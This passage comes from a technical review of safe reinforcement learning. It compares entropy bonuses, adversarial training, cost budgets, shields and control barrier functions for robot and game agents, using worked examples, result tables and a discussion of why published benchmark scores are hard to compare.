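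When π is proportional to exp(Q/α), π_safe is proportional to exp(Q/α) over the permitted actions and zero elsewhere. It is exactly the maximum-entropy policy for the same task without the blocked actions. The designer can therefore choose the temperature α to suit learning or robustness, and automatic tuning of α cannot give the blocked actions any probability.

All of this depends on the shield being correct. If the safety rule misses a dangerous action, the policy can still take that action, and a higher temperature may make it more likely to do so.

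A shield that only reweights actions by their probability of being safe, as in Ascari and colleagues' method, has a different effect. Applied to a maximum-entropy policy, it gives

π_safe(a | s) ∝ exp( [Q(s, a) + α ln P(safe | s, a)] / α ).

This is the same as deducting α ln(1/P) from the action's value. At α = 1, an action with a 1% chance of being safe loses 4.6 points, so the agent will still prefer it if it is worth 10 points more than the alternatives. At α = 0.1, it loses only 0.46. Ascari and colleagues used PPO, so they didn't test this case, but the calculation suggests that a designer who combines this kind of shield with SAC should also set a firm cut-off.

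The entropy bonus can still keep a shielded agent away from danger, as it did on the fenced grid of Massiani and colleagues, but only if the algorithm computes entropy over the permitted actions. If it uses the entropy of the original policy, the agent receives the full bonus even at the edge and has no incentive to stay away from it.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, use the permitted actions in this way. Their agent learns from a mixture of recorded and new experience. A maximum-entropy learner proposes an action, and a component called the Guardian replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies a given safety rule. The critics' target uses the rescaled policy:

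y = r + γ( E[Q(s′, a′)] + αH(π_safe) ), with a′ drawn from π_safe.

(The printed target subtracts the entropy, which conflicts with the paper's own definition of the soft value and would discourage randomness.)

The agent's policy differs slightly from the one its critics evaluate. Suppose the agent proposes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule forbids the third. Rescaling the probabilities of the two permitted actions gives 0.625 and 0.375. Replacing the third action with the nearest permitted one gives 0.5 each if the nearest is the second. Cai and colleagues' proof that the value updates converge applies to an exact version that always takes the best permitted action, so it does not cover this mismatch or the errors of neural networks.

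### When the learner does not know its action was replaced

Suppose a robot proposes to sprint on a wet floor, and a post-shield makes it walk instead, which earns 4 points. If the learner stores this as the result of sprinting, the critic learns that sprinting on a wet floor is worth 4, although without the shield it would end in a fall. The critic then assigns both actions the same value, so training doesn't discourage the policy from proposing the dangerous one. An entropy bonus makes this worse, because the agent can spread its proposals over the blocked actions without losing reward.

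Pranger and Könighofer warn that post-shields can bias learning in this way. Their pre-shields avoid the problem because the agent chooses only from permitted actions, but the learning algorithm must handle a changing list of those actions.

Cai and colleagues tested a version in which the Guardian still blocks actions but the critics use ordinary targets again. The table gives scores in three Atari games.

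| Version | Breakout | Crazy Climber | Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 562 | 124,632 | 17,464 |
| Guardian with ordinary targets | 416 | 108,962 | 13,478 |
| No Guardian | 434 | 102,264 | 13,867 |

Using ordinary targets instead of adjusted ones lowered the score in all six games tested. In Breakout and Qbert, blocking actions without adjusting the targets was slightly worse than not blocking them at all. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so these two small differences could be due to chance, but the drop from the full method is large.

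These scores measure success at the games. In a separate safety test on Seaquest, the full method ran for a median of 9,634 steps before its first violation, compared with 4,156 for the next best method. An active shield with a complete rule would have prevented every violation, so either the rule missed some dangers or the Guardian was off for this test.

Storing the executed action instead of the proposed one removes the false record, but the data then contain no examples of blocked actions, so a critic may overestimate their value. In Cai and colleagues' method, the actor still learns from the critics' value estimates for all actions, including blocked ones, so it may keep proposing an action that the Guardian always blocks.

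### Control barrier functions with SAC

In continuous control, small corrections are often enough to keep a robot safe. A control barrier function h(s) is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The robot stays safe if h never falls faster than a rate proportional to its current value:

dh/dt ≥ −κh.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall, h is its distance from the wall and κ is 1 per second. The condition limits its speed to 2 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres and to 0.5 metres per second at half a metre. The permitted speed shrinks with the distance, so the robot never hits the wall. If a slope could increase the robot's speed by as much as 0.1 metres per second, a robust version of the condition lowers the limit at half a metre to 0.4 metres per second.

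Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, put such a filter between SAC and the robot. SAC proposes an action, and the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. If SAC proposes 1.2 metres per second for the robot near the wall, the filter reduces this to 0.4. The designer must know the main dynamics, and a Gaussian process learns the remaining disturbances. The filter may have to relax the condition if no action can satisfy it, so the guarantee requires a suitable barrier function and accurate uncertainty estimates.

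To avoid the bias, Emam and colleagues train the critic on the executed action. The actor's update also accounts for how the executed action changes with the proposal. If every proposal above 0.4 leads to the same speed, the actor can learn that proposing a higher value gains nothing. However, SAC's entropy bonus is still based on the proposals, so it can reward randomness that the filter removes.

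They compared this method with SAC behind the same filter but without the correction in its updates, using ten runs per task. For a robot steering around circular obstacles, the correction made little difference. In the second task, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to avoid collisions while accelerating as little as possible. The filter sometimes made the car brake or accelerate sharply. The agent that ignored these corrections failed to learn a useful policy in several runs, while the agent that accounted for them learned much faster. No collisions or other safety violations occurred in any experiment.

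Accounting for the filter also ties the policy to the obstacles present in training. The critic learns low values for the areas around them, and those values stay low after the obstacles move. Emam and colleagues therefore tried a modular version, whose critic learns the value of the executed action but estimates later rewards as if the filter would never intervene again. The table shows how often each policy reached its goal in 200 new layouts.

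| Training | Ground robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles and no filter | 81% | 87% |
| Baseline with filter | 21% | 34% |
| Filter included in all updates | 17% | 52% |
| Modular version | 63% | 69% |

An agent that will always work under the same constraints should learn the filter's full effect. If the constraints will change, the modular version is better.

### Safe sets learned against an adversary

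A barrier function is useful only if the robot can always satisfy its condition, and such a function is hard to design for a complex robot. The agent can instead learn which states are viable while an adversary tries to make it fail.

Let h(s) be the current safety margin, such as the distance from a wall, with negative values for failure. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent plays as safely as possible against the worst disturbances. It satisfies

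V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a, min over b, of V(s′) },

where a is the agent's action and b is the adversary's. Ordinary values add up rewards, but this one keeps only the worst moment. Suppose the margin is 0.5 now. The worst disturbance after action A leads to a state with a value of 0.2, and the worst after action B leads to −0.1. The agent should choose A, and V(s) is 0.2.

States where V(s) is zero or more form the robust invariant set, the part of the viability kernel from which the agent can stay safe even under the worst disturbances. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an object that must stay within 2 metres of the centre. The agent can accelerate it by up to 1 metre per second squared, and disturbances can add or subtract 0.5. At 1.2 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 1 metre per second,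 the object has 0.8 metres left. It needs 0.5 metres to stop without disturbances, but 1 metre against the worst ones, so this state is in the viability kernel but outside the robust invariant set. A neural network trained on this task learned boundaries that closely matched the exact ones.

Repeating the update above is not certain to converge to the right answer, so Li and colleagues add a discount factor:

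V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{ h(s), max over a, min over b, of V(s′) }.

They prove that an exact version, with finitely many states and actions, converges steadily to a unique solution, which approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1. A lower γ can make a state look safe even when a crash is unavoidable. If the margin is 1 until a crash k steps later, where the value is −1, the computed safety value is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive for a crash 70 steps away, so a robot that acts fifty times a second looks safe until about 1.4 seconds before the crash.

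A designer can use the safety value to filter actions. The task policy stays in control while its action has a safety value of at least zero, and a safety policy takes over otherwise. AdvEx-RL's intervening policy works similarly but with a more cautious critic. A neural network's estimate of this value may be wrong, so the filter needs a margin. Requiring an estimate of at least 0.1 would be enough if the error never exceeded 0.1, but the largest error is unknown, as it is for ProSh's critic.

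Li and colleagues combined the safety value with SAC in an algorithm called SAC-RIS. It uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the policy to choose actions with a safety value of at least zero, but it doesn't block unsafe actions. As written, the multiplier rises only when the average safety value over a batch is negative, so many states with high safety values could offset a dangerous one. The adversary also targets only safety, so the return has no worst-case guarantee.

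Li and colleagues tested SAC-RIS on balancing a pole on a moving cart and on flying a simulated quadrotor between two heights. The disturbances could be up to half as strong as the agent's controls. Over five runs, the trained policies had no violations against the adversary from SAC-RIS. SAC-Lagrangian had many, and so did a method that learns a safe set without considering disturbances. The comparison with the latter method is good evidence for including the adversary. But SAC-RIS was tested against the same adversary it had trained with, and a new one might have exposed other weaknesses. There were also considerable violations during training, so Li and colleagues recommend training in a simulator.

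### Getting the two learners to settle

Training an agent and an adversary together can produce endless cycles, as it did in the bracing game. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for robot safety, in a task where the agent has to reach a target while avoiding a failure region.

In the SAC-based version of MAGICS, both players receive an entropy bonus. The adversary learns faster than the agent, so it can adapt to each change in the agent's policy. The critic's update also accounts for how both players will respond to its new estimates. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, where the agent cannot improve its worst case with a small change to its policy.

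This kind of convergence does not guarantee safety. A better policy may exist further away, the robot may still fail at the equilibrium, and training may start too far from it for the theorem to apply. Wang and colleagues tested MAGICS in simulations and on a real four-legged robot with 36 state variables. They report that its policies were consistently more robust than those from the best earlier method, and that the robot's gait held up better than one from a non-game method when they tugged the robot with varying force.

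### One value for reward and safety

A safety filter that doesn't account for the task can conflict with a task policy that doesn't account for safety. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a filter intervenes only near the boundary of the safe set, so the robot moves jerkily if the task policy keeps choosing actions that would cross it.

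Their alternative is a single joint value. When γ is close to 1, it is approximately

Q(s, a, b) = min{ r + E[V(s′)], Q_safe(s, a, b) },

where V(s′) is the joint value of the next state under the agent's best action and the adversary's worst response. Q_safe is the safety value of the agent's current policy. The safety value caps the task value. Suppose a fast route has a task value of 50 and a safety value of 20, and a slower one has values of 40 and 45. Their joint values are 20 and 40, so the agent takes the slower route.

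The two values need comparable scales. If returns are around 200 and safety margins are a few centimetres, the cap always applies and the agent ignores its task. Rao and colleagues therefore rescale the margin. The scaling factor affects how much task return the agent will give up for a wider margin. Unlike a penalty weight, it does not change which states count as failures, because a margin of zero stays at zero.

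Learning the joint value is harder than learning either part alone. Each update converges if the other value stays fixed, but when both are learned together, a small change in the joint value can switch the agent to a different action, which abruptly changes the safety value of its policy. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value faster than the joint value. For finitely many states, actions and disturbances, they prove that learning converges to a set of optimal solutions, whose policies always stay safe and earn the best return possible under that condition.

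They also trained neural networks on continuous control tasks from Gymnasium and Safety-Gymnasium under adversarial disturbances. Training was stable, and the final policies had close to zero violations. The theorem's guarantee of zero violations does not apply to neural networks or to violations during training.

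## The methods compared

A fair comparison would change only the safety method, and Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) come close to this in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They took one method for moving a safe agent to a new environment and tried three ways of making it robust: an entropy bonus, random noise on the agent's actions, and an adversary that interferes with those actions.

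### Three ways to train a robust guide

Yang and colleagues' guided safe exploration uses a guide trained in a simulator to supervise a student in the real task. Its guarantee assumes that the dynamics relevant to safety are the same in the simulator and the real task. Zubia and colleagues dropped this assumption because a real robot may be heavier than the simulated one or have less grip.

All their guides kept the cost budget and the original reward for distance moved. Some also received a bonus for policy entropy at temperature α. For the others, the researchers mixed random noise or an adversary's action into each action with weight w, as in NR-MDP. The adversary's objective was to raise the cost, not to lower the reward.

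Zubia and colleagues prove that a guide will be safe in the real task if two conditions hold. The guide must be safe in the simulator under every change in dynamics up to the largest gap between the simulator and any version of the real task, and the real budget must be no stricter than the simulator's. The result follows almost directly from its assumptions. It doesn't show how much noise or entropy is needed to cover a given gap, and if the gap is too large, there may be no safe policy.

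The experiments used a small simulated robot with a throttle and steering. Environment 1 had one hazard in the centre and a budget of 5. Environment 2 had five hazards and a budget of 8, and Environment 3 had eight hazards, eight movable vases and a budget of 25. In the last two, the obstacles changed position every 2,000 steps. To vary the dynamics, the researchers multiplied the robot's mass and friction by eight values each, from 0.5 to 1.5, which gave 64 combinations.

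Under the original dynamics, all guides learned to be safe and earned similar returns, except the entropy guides with α of 0.1 or more, which learned no useful policy. The table shows the expected cost of the noise and adversary guides under the worst of the 64 combinations.

| w | Noise, Env. 1 | Noise, Env. 2 | Noise, Env. 3 | Adversary, Env. 1 | Adversary, Env. 2 | Adversary, Env. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
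| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.06 | 843 | 353 | 635 | 880 | 770 | 220 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 | 840 | 627 | 338 |
| 0.17 | 781 | 693 | 725 | 484 | 714 | 166 |
| 0.23 | 2 | 91 | 286 | 791 | 773 | 460 |
| 0.29 | 3 | 96 | 859 | 39 | 234 | 700 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 272 | 834 | 743 | 211 | 255 |

Only two guides stayed within budget in the worst case, both trained with random noise in Environment 1. In Environments 2 and 3, every guide exceeded its budget even on average over the 64 combinations.

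The entropy guides used a different base algorithm, so their results without a bonus also differ. When α was raised from 0 to 0.001, their worst-case cost rose from 147 to 594 in Environment 1, but fell from 669 to 551 in Environment 2 and from 893 to 878 in Environment 3.

In each environment, a guide trained with random noise had the lowest cost, so the adversary showed no advantage over this much simpler method. But these figures come from a single batch of guides, and Zubia and colleagues warn against using them to compare strengths. In Environment 3, the cost of the noise guides jumps from 90 to 725 between neighbouring values of w, probably because of luck in training. The evidence on entropy is weaker still, because the worst-case results cover only one very small bonus. Eysenbach and Levine found more favourable results for entropy when body masses were changed, but they measured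 return, not cost.

### Which guides transferred safely

A guide that stands still is safe whatever the robot weighs, but the student learns nothing from it. Zubia and colleagues therefore also compared a guided student's safety cost in its first 2,000 steps with the safety cost of a student learning from scratch.

When the students used SAC, 39 of the 42 guides reduced this cost on average over the 64 combinations, but all 42 increased it under the worst combination, by 19% to 264%. Even the noise guide with w = 0.29 from Environment 1 increased it, although its worst-case cost was only 3 when it acted alone. Guides may increase the worst-case cost because they take over only after the first unsafe step, when a heavy robot with little grip may already be sliding through a hazard.

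Students with a deterministic policy and strong added noise did better. Their guides reduced the initial cost by 72% to 92% on average, and only two guides increased it in the worst case. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for SAC, because the unguided students also differed.

The researchers tested one robust guide in a complete transfer, using the noise guide with w = 0.29 from Environment 2. The student's robot had 1.5 times the original mass and half the friction. This student was safe from the start, with a cost reduction of nearly 100%, and it began with a much higher return than a student with an ordinary guide. The researchers did not run this test with an adversary or entropy guide, so it is unknown whether those would also transfer almost without violations.

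### An illustration with a cliff

An invented example shows how the methods can lead to different choices. A robot can reach its goal in five steps, either along a cliff edge for a return of 10 or by a detour for a return of 8. Each step has one good action on the edge and two equally good ones on the detour. A fall carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip before the robot earns the 10. Once on the edge, the robot cannot leave it before the end. Rewards are not discounted.

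An agent that maximises return takes the path along the edge if it never slips in training. If 1% of steps later turn into slips, and every slip on the edge is a fall, it will fall on 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of its trips, since each trip takes five steps along the edge.

**Entropy.** The detour has a soft value of 8 + 5α ln 2, which exceeds the edge's value of 10 once the temperature α is above about 0.58. At α = 1, the agent takes the detour 81% of the time, or always if it follows the mode of its policy. It prefers the detour only because that route offers more good actions, since it knows nothing about slips. If the edge had two good actions per step and the detour one, the entropy bonus would favour the edge at every temperature. A bonus for state entropy would make the agent use both routes and take the edge on at least half of its trips.

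**An adversary.** If an adversary controls 1% of steps, as in PR-MDP, the edge is worth 0.951 × 10 − 0.049 × 100, or about 4.6, so the agent takes the detour. It would take the detour whenever the adversary controlled more than about 0.4% of steps. An NR-MDP adversary with w = 0.01 could change a motor command by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. That might never cause a fall, in which case the agent would stay on the edge.

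The critic of SAAC's adversary would count a fall from the edge as certain, because it estimates risk as if the adversary chose every later action. If we ignore the entropy bonuses, the agent takes the detour once its weight on that risk exceeds 2, no matter how rare slips actually are.

**A budget.** The designer now removes the 100-point penalty and limits falls to 2% of episodes. If training includes the slips, taking the edge gives an average return of 9.5 and a 4.9% risk of falling. The best policy within the budget takes the edge in about 41% of episodes (0.02/0.049) and has an average return of 8.6. The multiplier λ settles at about 31, so the budget acts like a penalty of about 31 points per fall. With the original penalty of 100, the agent would never take the edge. If training includes no slips, it records no falls, and the agent always takes the edge.

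A shield permits the robot to step onto the edge if its model leaves out slips. If the model includes them, the shield calculates a 4.9% risk in stepping onto the edge and forbids it at a threshold of 2%. The risk is this high because the robot can't leave the edge once it is there. If it could step away safely at any time, each step would carry a risk of only 1%, so the shield would permit all five steps.

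Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit can also replace chance events with an adversary's choices. The adversary could then cause a slip at any time, so the shield would forbid the edge at any threshold below 100%.

| Method | Trips along the edge | Trips with a fall, if 1% of steps slip |
|---|---|---|
| Return only, trained without slips | 100% | 4.9% |
| Policy entropy, α = 1, trained without slips | 19% | 0.9% |
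| Adversary that takes over 1% of steps | 0% | 0% |
| Budget of 2%, trained with slips | 41% | 2.0% |
| Budget of 2%, trained without slips | 100% | 4.9% |
| Shield that ignores slips | 100% | 4.9% |
| Shield that includes slips, 2% threshold | 0% | 0% |

### What each family needs and offers

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some prior knowledge of the dynamics. Methods that protect an agent while it learns therefore require more from the designer than methods that only aim for a safe final policy.

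| | Entropy | Adversary | Budget | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A suitable temperature and a large enough failure penalty | The type and strength of disturbance, and usually a simulator | A cost signal and a limit | A safety rule, plus a model, a backup controller or an accurate safety critic |
| When it protects | Mainly after training | After training | Mainly after training | During and after training, once the model or critic is accurate |
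| Changes covered | Some changes to rewards, blocked routes and noisy actions | Disturbances like those in training | None beyond the training conditions | Those included in the model |
| Form of guarantee | A lower bound on worst-case return; nearly safe actions if the penalty is large enough | The best worst case, if training finds the equilibrium | Average cost within the limit, if training finds the solution | A limit on risk or expected cost, if the model or critic is right |
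| Cost in return | Small at low temperatures; can cause failure in precise tasks | Often lower when nothing disturbs the agent | Whatever the limit rules out | Whatever the blocked actions would have earned |
| Cost in computation | Very little | A second learner, and often several times the experience | A cost critic and a multiplier | Risk calculations before training, or a check at every step |

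The table describes the basic form of each family, from which some methods, such as CPO, depart.

### Which methods combine well

An entropy bonus does not limit cost, so it needs to be combined with a method that does, such as a budget or a shield. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested SAC with and without a Lagrange multiplier on four simulated tasks. Plain SAC exceeded the cost limit in all four, including one where PPO without a budget stayed below it. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit in all four. In two of them, its cost was only 5.4 and 0.4 against a limit of 25, and its reward was lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian, which used more of the budget.

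A budget needs some protection against changed dynamics. Zubia and colleagues' guides combine a budget with noise or an adversary. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) starts from domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random during training. Domain randomisation is practical but can still lead to unsafe behaviour, while provably robust methods are hard to scale. SPiDR adds pessimism to the randomisation to get a guarantee with a manageable amount of computation.

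Vignola and colleagues use samples in place of an adversary. Their algorithm learns a model of the dynamics, draws several versions that fit the data, and looks for a policy that meets the budget in all of them. As data accumulate, the versions become more alike and the policy can be less cautious. The proof can require a very large number of samples, though far fewer were enough in the experiments.

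*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that combines a budget with a shield. The designer supplies a cautious fallback policy, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, the algorithm adds up the cost so far, the expected cost of taking the action and then following the fallback, and a margin for uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6, the expected further cost is 3 and the margin is 2. The total is 11, which is over the budget, so the fallback takes over.

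The agent practises in a learned model where an episode ends whenever the fallback would step in. The final reward is then a low estimate of what the fallback would earn, so the agent learns to avoid triggering the fallback if it can safely earn more without it. With high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, assuming, among other things, that the fallback is safe and the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable.

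SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the fallback had trained on. On a real remote-controlled race car, it also stayed within budget and earned roughly twice the fallback's reward. These results are stronger than a budget alone usually gives during learning, but they depend on having a safe policy to start with.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

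Researchers measure safety in different ways, and their figures cannot be converted into one another. *SafeTAC* counts all violations during training, AdvEx-RL's safety score depends on when the first violation occurs, and most budget methods report the final policy's average cost.

Budgets also differ between papers. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a limit of 5, while Tomilin and colleagues use 25. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) divides each cost by its limit and averages the results over three limits. A budget may also be too loose to test a safety method. In two of the eight CRAX tasks, PPO stayed within the limit at the easiest level without being trained to, so a safe score there is weak evidence that a safety method works.

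A policy with a low cost can also be useless. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tested CPQ, which learns from recorded data. CPQ met its cost budget in four tasks, but its reward collapsed in three of them. In the larger mazes of the successor-representation paper, most methods were either high or low on both reward and cost, and some got stuck in corners because they overreacted to the unsafe squares.

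Even with the same tasks and budget, the ranking of methods depends on the measure used. Tomilin and colleagues ran seven safe methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. P3O, which penalises cost above the limit, most often had the highest return among the safe methods, in 8 of the 24 cases, but exceeded the limit in 29% of all cases. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 96% of cases but had the highest safe return in only two. At the easiest level, P3O was also faster on average than the Lagrangian methods but accumulated the largest violations during training in nearly every task.

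A baseline's settings can matter as much as the safety method. In a task where a robot pushes a block, lowering PPO's limit on each policy update from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, and they overtook FOCOPS. Researchers who tune their own method more carefully than the baselines could produce a lead this large by accident.

Many results also come from too few training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times and calculated how uncertain the average score would have been with fewer runs. The margin of error was about 90% of the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two tasks, the first three runs happened to have similar scores, so the average looked more certain than it was.

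Robustness results are also hard to compare because each paper chooses its own disturbances, and a method that copes with a heavier robot may fail against false sensor readings. Even tasks with the same name can differ between benchmarks. CRAX took several tasks from Safety-Gymnasium but made some of them harder, with more goals and denser hazards, so Tomilin and colleagues warn that scores on these tasks are not comparable between the two.
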